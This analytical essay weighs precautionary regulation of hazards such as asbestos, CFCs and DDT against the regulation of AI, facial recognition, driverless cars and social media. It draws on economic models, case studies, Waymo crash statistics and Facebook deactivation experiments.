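The European Environment Agency, which collects environmental information for the EU, looked for evidence in past hazards. Its first study, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), contains 14 case studies, ranging from overfishing to mad cow disease. The editors asked an expert on each hazard to date the first credible warning, describe what the authorities did, and set out the costs and benefits. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told these experts to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

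According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, effective action usually came years or decades after a warning, and in some cases more than a century after. Doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896, and a credible warning about asbestos followed in 1898. Action on CFCs was quick by comparison, with the Montreal Protocol coming 13 years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis.

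Officials sometimes took a lack of research to mean there was no danger. After British scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, the government assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves. Nobody began to test that assumption until 1989, and it turned out to be wrong. In the 1960s a British committee warned that feeding antibiotics to healthy farm animals could breed resistant bacteria, but governments did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

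The agency also distinguished three kinds of incomplete knowledge. Analysts face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and ignorance when they have not thought of some of the outcomes. The 30% threshold above works only for risk. CFCs were a case of ignorance until 1974, because nobody who assessed them in the 1930s considered the ozone layer.

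Long life and wide spread are reasons for caution about a substance even before anyone has identified a danger. CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and spread around the whole planet. Anyone who had noticed this could have predicted that, if a problem did appear, it would take many years to go away. The European proposal on PFAS is based on the same reasoning. This reasoning would not have helped with hazards that break down quickly.

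### Did the agency pick its cases because they went wrong?

The European Environment Agency added more cases, including leaded petrol, DDT and tobacco smoke, in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). According to the report, an editorial team and a panel of advisers chose the topics. Some of the advisers came from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. The agency acknowledges that most cases in both volumes are false negatives.

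Choosing cases that way limits what they can prove. Suppose scientists raise 100 alarms and 14 turn out to be right. A book about those 14 will make every warning look worth heeding, but a government that acted on all 100 would have been wrong 86 times. To learn how often warnings come true, a researcher would have to track every warning from some past period. The cases are better evidence of why governments ignored correct warnings. The reason was often short-term economic and political pressure rather than a lack of information.

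The cases also give little evidence of how much earlier action would have been worth. *Late lessons from early warnings* identifies costs and benefits as the hardest question, and the agency doubts that anyone can credibly reduce them to one figure. Maynard, in a review of the same title, agreed that regulators should have paid more attention in some cases but found others "a little less clear". He considered the chapters on PCBs and on hormones in livestock among the more controversial.

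For the first volume, the agency had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, and found none good enough to include. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for the second, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, most of them from four publications, and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

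| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Loss of the ozone layer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is more confident than the count supports. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36 of the 88. The evidence on some of them already points that way. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

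The definition also leaves out overreactions by the public. In a comment on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, pointed to the MMR scare, which led parents to leave children unvaccinated. The group wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner had classed the case as undecided, when they had listed it as an alarm that no regulator acted on. The scare still did real harm, which a count limited to regulators' actions cannot include.

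The definition also leaves out rules that are too strict about a real danger, such as the 1989 ban on asbestos pipe. Hansen and Tickner class DDT as a real risk, but KwaZulu-Natal had to start using it again to control malaria.

They suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators already demand a lot of evidence before they act. This is probably right, but it weakens their conclusion. If regulators acted on weaker evidence, they would catch more real dangers and also raise more false alarms, and we cannot predict the ratio of the two from the existing count.

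### What the false alarms cost

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it feared a repeat of the previous year's crop disease. In 1976 a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme stopped, and the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, appeared in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

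The other two concerned saccharin and food irradiation. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism does not apply to people. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon after studies of animals fed irradiated food. It approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s, although irradiation kills bacteria that cause food poisoning.

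Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can correct false alarms quickly and that false alarms even encourage invention, as the saccharin warning encouraged other sweeteners. But Congress did not repeal the saccharin warning until 2000, and food irradiation was delayed by about 15 years. These errors did little harm mainly because shoppers had other sweeteners and food companies could improve hygiene.

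### What a year of waiting is worth

At a meeting about flu vaccination, one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long. The group had to judge whether what they would learn by waiting was worth the delay. A simple invented example shows how to calculate this.

A new technology yields benefits of 10 a year for three years. It also has a 0.2 probability of doing irreversible harm of 100. A regulator can allow it now, or test it for a year and allow it only if it proves safe. For simplicity, the test is free and always right, and there is no discounting.

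| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, harm irreversible | 30 | −70 | 10 |
| Test for a year first | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Deploy now, harm stoppable after a year at a cost of 20 | 30 | −10 | 22 |

Deploying now has a positive value, so an analyst who compared it only with a permanent ban would approve it. Testing first is better still, because it gives up 10 in each of the four cases out of five where the technology is harmless but avoids a loss of 70 in the fifth. Economists call this gain from keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for the decision whether to build on wild land, which is hard to restore afterward.

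The answer changes if the regulator can stop the harm. In the third row, the technology yields 10 in its first year, the regulator then spends 20 to end the harm, and society loses only 10 overall. Deploying now is then the best choice as long as stopping the harm costs less than 50. If the harm is irreversible, deploying now beats testing when the harm is below 70. At a harm of 100, deploying now is better if the chance of harm is below 12.5%.

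The quality of the test matters just as much. With these numbers, the value of testing is

16 × (share of harmful technologies caught − share of safe ones wrongly rejected)

A test that rejects no safe technologies therefore has to catch at least five of every eight harmful ones to beat deploying now. If only real use reveals the harm, a year of laboratory work leaves the regulator with the same gamble but only two years of benefits left, and the expected value is zero. A small trial might avoid this. If a tenth of the users try the technology for a year, and benefit and harm both shrink to a tenth, the expected value is 15, nearly as high as with the perfect test.

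### Adopting slowly, with the riskiest uses last

Generative AI has prompted economists to build fuller models of this choice. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers a new technology that every sector could use and that improves faster than the old one, but that may turn out to be dangerous. If it is, a disaster strikes at an unknown date and causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can no longer switch back to the old technology.

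Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident. In the main example, the initial probability that the technology is dangerous is 20%, and a dangerous technology reveals itself after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years, the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch when

N − O > p × λ × s × [O ÷ (r − g) + (d − 1) × N ÷ (r − G)]

Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, which improve at rates g and G. The discount rate is r, the current probability that the new technology is dangerous is p, and λ is the chance per year that a dangerous technology causes its disaster. The chance of being unable to switch back is s, and d is the yearly damage as a multiple of N. The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year, multiplied by what the sector would then lose, which is its old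 output plus the damage beyond the new technology's output.

Sectors with low damage pass this test first and the most dangerous ones last. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times output, that half of the sectors get stuck, that the old technology improves by 2% a year, and that the discount rate is 4%. Solving their formula with these values gives the best share of sectors to have switched:

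| Years | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as fear of a disaster fades. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the early years, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

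That second result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 6%, the same formula has the faster technology reach every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 32, so the order reverses. The inputs are also weak. The 20% probability is double the median answer that AI experts gave in a survey about existential risk, and that survey hardly measures the chance of more ordinary disasters.

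Companies in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems if the regulator knew the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a temporary ban in the sectors that could do the most damage, with companies in other sectors free to choose. They prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation if companies bear less than the full damage in every sector.

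The case for waiting depends mainly on the assumption that society learns about the danger just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans instead assumes that people learn about the harm by using the technology, according to the summary of his work in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023). It may then be best to adopt faster, especially if society can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people may learn from early use, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse.

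### A compulsory trial

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial on a small group reveals part of the harm. In their model, a single developer chooses how different a new algorithm will be from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects are harder to predict. Some harm falls on users, who take it into account when they decide what to pay. The rest falls on everybody, as when social media polarises an election.

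The developer is only one of the many people who suffer that wider harm. Suppose there are 99 households, and each user gains 100 after subtracting the harm to themselves. Each additional user also does some harm to all 99 households and the developer, 100 victims in all.

| Expected harm to each person from one more user | Developer's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Release | Release |
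| Between 1 and 100 | Release | Trial first, then withdraw if the estimate stays in this range |
| Above 100 | Trial first, then withdraw if the estimate stays in this range | The same |

The regulator is needed for the middle row. Economists would normally tax the developer for the harm, but Guerreiro and colleagues find two obstacles. If the state collects the tax after the harm occurs, the developer can lose no more than it has earned, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount. If the state collects the expected harm in advance, it has to decide whose estimate to use. An optimistic developer needs a higher tax than a pessimistic one, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

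They recommend a process closer to the approval of medicines, in which the regulator decides whether an algorithm needs a trial, studies the results, and then approves or forbids general release. A trial also makes it safer to pursue more novel algorithms. In one numerical example, a planner who had to release the algorithm to everyone at once would choose a novelty level of 0.16, and an unregulated developer would choose 0.6. A planner who could run a trial first would choose 10.7, because they could withdraw the algorithm if it failed.

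Even when a regulator must approve algorithms, under plausible conditions developers still choose ones that are too risky, because they ignore most of the harm to others. The regulator could threaten to reject anything except the ideal design. That threat isn't credible, because once a developer has built a useful algorithm that falls short of the ideal, society is better off if the regulator approves it.

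The recommendation works only if a small trial can reveal the harm and the technology can be completely withdrawn. Both conditions are reasonable for a medicine that harms the person who takes it, but doubtful for the model's example of a polarised election, since a trial on a few thousand people might never reveal that harm. Regulators would also need experts and computers of their own. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a count of 71 large AI models built by companies and only two built by government institutions.

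Callander and Li studied regulators who depend on companies for information. Established firms profit from existing products, so they share the regulator's interest in approving only real improvements. Newcomers have no such profits to lose, so they push for approval whether or not their product is an improvement. More competition can therefore leave the regulator with less reliable advice.

### Choosing between research paths

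Gans, in a paper revised in January 2025, asks which of two technologies scientists should work on when both could do the same job, either might be harmful, and only use can reveal the harm, with wider use revealing more. If the chance of harm starts at 20%, it stays there when nobody uses the technology. It falls to 11% if half the economy uses the technology without trouble, and to zero if the whole economy does.

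A regulator can spread research across two technologies so that society has an alternative if one proves harmful, but Gans finds that it is sometimes better to put more effort into the harmful one. Suppose technology A has a quality of 1 and turns out to do harm of 1.5. Society should stop using it. But if research raises its quality to 2, the benefits exceed the harm and it is worth using again. With these numbers, A should get more than half of the scientists if the untried alternative has more than a one-in-three chance of being equally harmful, and fewer than half if the chance is lower.

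This result holds only if the harm stays the same size while the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that damage grows in proportion to quality and is at least as large as the output. Then further progress never makes a harmful technology worth using, and usually makes things worse. CFCs fit neither assumption perfectly, but making them better refrigerants would not have saved any ozone, and governments were right to push industry towards another chemical.

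Gans warns that early bans on adoption or research could forgo the benefits of a harmful technology that may become worth using. He prefers to make companies pay for the harm they cause, and finds that this often works better than restricting them beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion because the developer in their model cannot pay for a disaster. Liability also works only if victims can show who caused their injuries, so it suits a case where a solvent poisons a worker in a known factory much better than a diffuse harm.

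## Is a computing technology like a hazardous substance?

In the economists' models, AI is a product that, like a new chemical, may turn out to be dangerous. Other writers compare it to specific substances.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compares asbestos to machine learning, the basis of modern AI, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In the Berkman Klein Center's *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?* (2019), he worries that machine learning is "all over the place" although nobody chose to install it, and that people may regret it only when it is too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports his example of a hidden fault, in which MIT students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat and Google's image software identified it as guacamole with 100% certainty. Software that reads medical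 scans could have similar faults, and thousands of hospitals might be using it before a doctor noticed.

The novelist Cory Doctorow also compares AI to asbestos, but he worries more about employers than about faults in the software. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), he predicts that companies will replace people with AI that cannot do their jobs. He expects that when investors stop paying for the AI, its makers will switch it off and nobody will be left to do the work. This prediction depends on AI doing the jobs badly, so it becomes less likely as AI improves.

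Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019). Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with those of other faces. Stark argues that people have long used bodily measurements to sort one another into races, so the software would be harmful even if it recognised every face perfectly. He wants governments to treat it like plutonium, which has a few tightly controlled uses, such as powering space probes. He says facial recognition should be "banned for almost all practical purposes", with possible exceptions such as a device that helps people with poor sight.

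In *They ban products, don't they?*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason answers people who think nobody can ban scientific progress. He argues that AI models are products, and that governments limit harmful products step by step until they ban them for most purposes, as they did with asbestos and leaded petrol. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban is impossible, but it doesn't show that AI does "vastly more harm than good", which is his own condition for a ban.

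### Montreal as a model

Several writers draw on the treaty that phased out CFCs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite it as a precedent for allowing only a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recommends a binding agreement against the "cognitive pollution" of social media. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* points out that governments agreed on a framework first, in 1985, and added limits two years later.

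The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, presents the Montreal Protocol on CFCs as a lesson for AI in its podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025). Most of the protocol's 198 parties joined after 1987, although the episode's summary says they all signed that year. The actual history is more encouraging for AI, because an agreement could start with the few countries that develop the most capable systems.

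*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol: scientists agreed on the danger, industry had alternatives, and poorer countries got financial help. Agreement on the danger is the hardest of these for AI. The British research institute Chatham House (2026) reports that even allies disagree over basic facts, and thinks rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol six months before scientists clearly linked CFCs to the ozone loss.

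### A clear order to give

Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), research director at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks governments were right to act on CFCs and leaded petrol. On a podcast, AdamSmithWorks' *Tech Panic, Then and Now* (2025), he gives two reasons. Both products harmed people other than their users, and in both cases government had a "nice clean lever", an order to take one chemical out of refrigerators or petrol. He thinks neither reason applies to computing. He says AI mostly affects the person who uses it, and that when critics of social media have to say what companies should change, they usually ask for transparency, which he calls another name for paperwork.

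Glock thinks television is the better precedent. Newton Minow, who headed the agency that licensed American broadcasters, called it a "vast wasteland". Glock argues that nobody could turn that complaint into a clear rule, and that officials gave licences to stations with political friends. He generally prefers lawsuits to approval in advance, but concedes that lawsuits could not have dealt with leaded petrol, because everybody had breathed the lead.

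He is too quick to say that AI affects mainly its users. It also affects people whom police cameras pick out of a crowd and people who lose money to fraudsters who write with AI. His demand for a clear order is harder to meet. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of the most capable models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But an order that inspectors can enforce may still do little good. Scientists could calculate how far CFC emissions had to fall to stop the gases building up, whereas nobody can yet calculate how much danger a given limit on AI would remove.

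### Nine points of comparison

How well the comparison holds depends on the technology. The table covers the hardest case, general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, translate and do many other tasks.

| Feature | Closest chemical case | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A thing the law can name | Asbestos, six minerals under one name | Favours rules for named uses |
| A measurable dose | DDT and human cancer, a risk Ruckelshaus could not quantify | Favours judgement over a numerical limit |
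| A known mechanism of harm | CFCs before 1985 | Favours early action if the harm would be grave and lasting |
| Range of uses | Asbestos | Counts against a total ban |
| Number of producers | CFCs | Favours control of production |
| Ease of copying | CFCs already in the air | Favours checks before release |
| Substitutes | CFCs in 1987 | Favours a phase-out date, if a substitute is likely |
| Entrenchment | Asbestos in buildings | Favours early limits |
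| Dependence on how people respond | Methyl parathion, which replaced DDT | Favours training and rules for users |

DDT is a single molecule that a chemist can test for. Facial recognition is nearly as easy to define, since a law can name software that identifies people by their faces. General-purpose AI is harder to define, so most proposals to limit it use a stand-in, the amount of computing used to train a model. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested forbidding training that takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They expect better methods to reduce the computing needed to train powerful models, so they would lower the limit over time.

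Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a limit on computing, because developers would still find better data and methods. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, regulators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep developers from building models with that ability. The treaty on CFCs did not have this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage however a company makes it.

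Names don't help either. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, points out that President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as everything that "artificial intelligence" already covers. So the term can no longer mark the point at which a more capable system needs closer checks.

Dose is harder to measure for a computing technology than for a hazardous substance. EPA estimated how many asbestos fibres people breathed in, and the Montreal Protocol weighted each CFC by its power to destroy ozone. Hours on social media are easy to count, but an hour of messages from friends is not the same dose as an hour of bullying. The amount of computing used to train an AI model roughly indicates how capable it is, but not how many people use it or what they do with it. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) add in *AI Challenges for Society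 and Ethics* that AI's effects are spread widely and hard to separate from those of other changes in society.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates direct routes to harm from indirect ones. A terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon is a direct route that an analyst can describe in advance. This resembles CFCs between 1974 and 1985, when chemists could write down the reactions but nobody had measured the damage. In Chin's example of an indirect route, automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. None of the three chemical cases involved a chain like that, and a regulator has much less reason to trust a forecast of it.

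### Few makers, free copies

General-purpose AI most resembles CFCs in how few organisations can make it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced models. Companies that rent out computers already track how much their customers use. Governments could therefore control production with quotas, as EPA did for CFCs.

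Once a developer publishes a model, its spread is harder to control than that of CFCs. A company that broke the CFC ban needed a factory to make every tonne, and air samples could reveal the gas. A published model is a file that anyone can copy easily, and air samples can't detect the copies. The developer cannot recall it, just as DuPont could not recall the CFCs already in the atmosphere. A developer that keeps the file on its own computers and only lets people send it requests can still switch the service off. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for models that a developer means to publish.

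### Passwords, plutonium and human drivers

Stark's best argument is about substitutes. He writes that using facial recognition to confirm someone's identity online is like heating homes with plutonium when other methods work just as well. This is close to the essential-use test, which may give a different answer for other uses. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) reports that people who want regulation without a ban give the example of finding a missing child, for which a password is no substitute.

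Stark's claim that the harm lies in the technique itself is weaker. Plutonium is radioactive however it is used. A phone that checks its owner's face and a police camera that searches a crowd both turn faces into numbers, but only the camera lets the police follow strangers. Stark would answer that harmless uses, such as cartoon masks that copy a user's expression, make people accept the dangerous ones. That may be true, but then the danger comes from what the police do later, and a government could forbid that directly.

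The substitutes for general-purpose AI are narrower systems, safer designs or people. Hausenloy and colleagues would leave systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection alone, and would have their laboratory develop safer designs for the rest. They compare these designs with unleaded petrol, which was less competitive at first but eventually replaced leaded petrol. They admit there is little evidence yet that the safer designs work. The substitute for a driverless car is a human driver, and human drivers also cause fatal crashes.

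The asbestos comparison is strongest on how hard a technology is to remove once it is in wide use. The US ban of 2024 left far more asbestos in buildings than it kept out of new products. A company can replace a program overnight, but it may be unable to go back to doing the work without one if the people who once did it have left, as Doctorow predicts. *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, another episode from the Center for Humane Technology, compares AI with PFAS and urges people to act before AI is "irreversibly entangled in our society". Stark cites Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want facial recognition banned before people forget what it is like to be in public without a machine identifying them.

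An asbestos fibre injures a worker whatever the worker thinks of it, whereas the effect of computing often depends on who is in charge. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow explains that some people delight in working with AI because they use it as an assistant, while others are miserable because they are made to assist it. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he similarly argues that who a machine works for, and on whom, matters far more than what it does. This fits badly with his own comparison of AI to asbestos, which would have been just as deadly if the workers had owned the factory.

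Methyl parathion is a closer match to computing, because its danger depended on how farmers handled it, and the government responded with training. People's responses to computing also change as they learn to distrust faked pictures and fraudsters learn new tricks, so an estimate of harm goes out of date much faster than an estimate of the cancer risk from asbestos fibres.

### One model, many uses

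The EPA could ban asbestos shingles and still allow asbestos diaphragms in chlorine plants because they were separate products, but a student, a novelist and a fraudster can all use the same general-purpose model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) examine two ways of removing one ability from a model and find neither reliable.

One way to remove unwanted knowledge from an AI model is to remove the material that taught it. A model stores what it has learned as a huge set of numbers, and engineers cannot find and delete the ones that hold a particular fact. They have to train a new model without the unwanted material, which is often too expensive. Even then, the new model may infer what was left out. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man could still end up able to draw him, and one trained without instructions for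 making a poison might piece them together from ordinary chemistry.

The other way is to block unwanted answers with a filter. But a filter examines the text, and the harm depends on how someone uses it. A convincing fake letter from a bank could be used in a fraud or in a course that teaches people to spot one. Bogen and colleagues compare this with the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or write a Broadway musical. A filter strict enough to stop every fraud would also stop much honest work.

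In an invented example, a model brings benefits worth 100 a year, and one misuse of it does harm worth 30. A filter blocks 80% of the misuse but also, by mistake, 10% of the benefits.

| Choice | Benefits | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Filter | 90 | 6 | 84 |
| Ban on the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on the misuse alone, if that were possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |

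With a chemical, the regulator can often choose the last row by banning one product. With the model, the best available choice is the filter, which is worth 16 less. The filter is worth using only if it blocks less than 24% of the benefits. If the misuse did harm worth 500, the filter would leave a net loss of 10, and banning the model would be best. A ban on a general-purpose technology can therefore be justified, but the harm has to be much larger because the ban also ends every good use.

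### Deciding use by use

Regulators have controlled substances whose harm varied from use to use. Ruckelshaus ended the use of DDT on cotton but kept it for disease control, and the members of the Montreal Protocol exempted asthma inhalers. Governments can often do the same with computing by regulating the organisations that use it. A health agency can approve software that reads scans, and a city can stop its own police from using facial recognition, as San Francisco did in 2019, without judging the technology as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors works the same way.

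Regulating each use separately is a strong reply to critics who say that computing is too varied to regulate like a chemical. This approach worked for DDT and asbestos because officials could see who was using the substance and for what. The eight chlorine plants that used asbestos were easy to inspect, and only a few health officials needed DDT. Regulators can identify hospitals, police forces, banks and car makers just as easily, but not a fraudster working at home, whose fraud the police will usually learn of only after somebody has lost money.

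Rules for each use also miss dangers that come from the model itself. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that some abilities appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after millions of people have started using a model. If such an ability were very dangerous, rules for hospitals and banks would not contain it. A limit on what developers may train or release would work better, and the CFC quotas are a better precedent for such a limit than the asbestos rules.

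### Which parts of the method carry over

Regulators can compare options, choose a baseline and study substitutes for a computing technology as they would for a chemical. For driverless cars they can also use the same arithmetic, because analysts can count deaths per mile and compare them with those of human drivers. Facial recognition suits the essential-use test better, since much of the harm is a loss of privacy and liberty that has no agreed monetary value. For social media and general-purpose AI, the least reliable step is estimating how many cases of harm would be avoided by reducing exposure, and its reliability depends on what researchers can measure. A regulator can still ask of each use, as Ruckelshaus did, how much people need it and what would replace it.

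A fixed definition, a limit based on a known dose and detection of violations in the air do not carry over to general-purpose AI, and neither does the assumption that a ban should last. Nobody had to decide when factories could start making CFCs again, but many people who would limit AI want its benefits later, once it is safe. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the one on ozone, and found none that set out conditions for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what developers must show before the limit rises. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a data centre large enough to train a leading model.

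## Can the diffuse effects of computing be measured well enough to weigh?

Driverless cars are nearly as simple to weigh as a solvent, because their main benefit and main harm can both be measured in injuries. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

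Waymo's researchers had to construct the human baseline from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes. They then raised the result because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, which were also 82% rarer.

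Waymo publishes its data and has put its methods through peer review, but it is still evaluating itself. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers went through the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, instead of raising the human count as Waymo does. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

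### What the crash figures leave out

Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, which answers most of the objection. The baseline also can't be adjusted for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than a baseline of newer cars in a study that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo.

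The lack of reliable data on deaths is a more serious gap. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about three over Waymo's mileage, too few for a reliable comparison. But Waymo had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than expected from its baseline. The Department of Transportation values a serious injury at 10.5% of a statistical life, or about $1.5 million in 2025. If each of those crashes would have seriously injured one person, avoiding them was worth about $82 million, or 30 cents per mile.

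A regulator would set other effects against that sum, such as taxi drivers' lost work and any extra traffic. Waymo says that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes overall. That threshold is too low, because at 18% of the human crash rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced without increasing crashes. But trips that would otherwise have been by train or on foot, and empty miles between passengers, replace no human driving.

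All of this depends on one company's choice to publish its mileage. Other operators must report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

The benefits and harms of social media have no common unit. Economists usually measure the benefit by the payment users would accept to quit, while most of the suspected harm is unhappiness. The best way to measure both is to pay people to quit and track how their happiness changes.

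In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Americans through Facebook advertisements and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for the four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. People who overstate their price in such an experiment risk missing an offer they would have accepted, so they have a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then paid $102 to a random group of those who had asked for less than that to deactivate, and compared them with the others who had asked for less than $102.

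Two larger experiments, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that in each experiment one group received $150 to stay away for six weeks and the other $25 to stay away for just the first week. Paying both groups meant that everyone knew they were in a study about leaving. The table gives the effect on mood in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers differ.

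| Experiment | Users | Time away | Improvement in mood | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,743 priced, about 1,670 randomised | Four weeks | 0.09 | Median $100, mean $180 for four weeks |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks, against one | 0.060 | Only people who would accept $25 a week could join |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks, against one | 0.041 | Only people who would accept $25 a week could join |

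These gains are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person in the middle of the range past about 2.4% of other people, whereas psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve mood by 0.27 on average. The Instagram result is also not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the 61 outcomes they examined. But the Facebook results agree well with others. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and, combining its result with earlier ones, estimates an improvement of 0.05.

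In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook gained an hour a day, spent some of it with friends and family, and became less polarised in their political views. But they also knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations.

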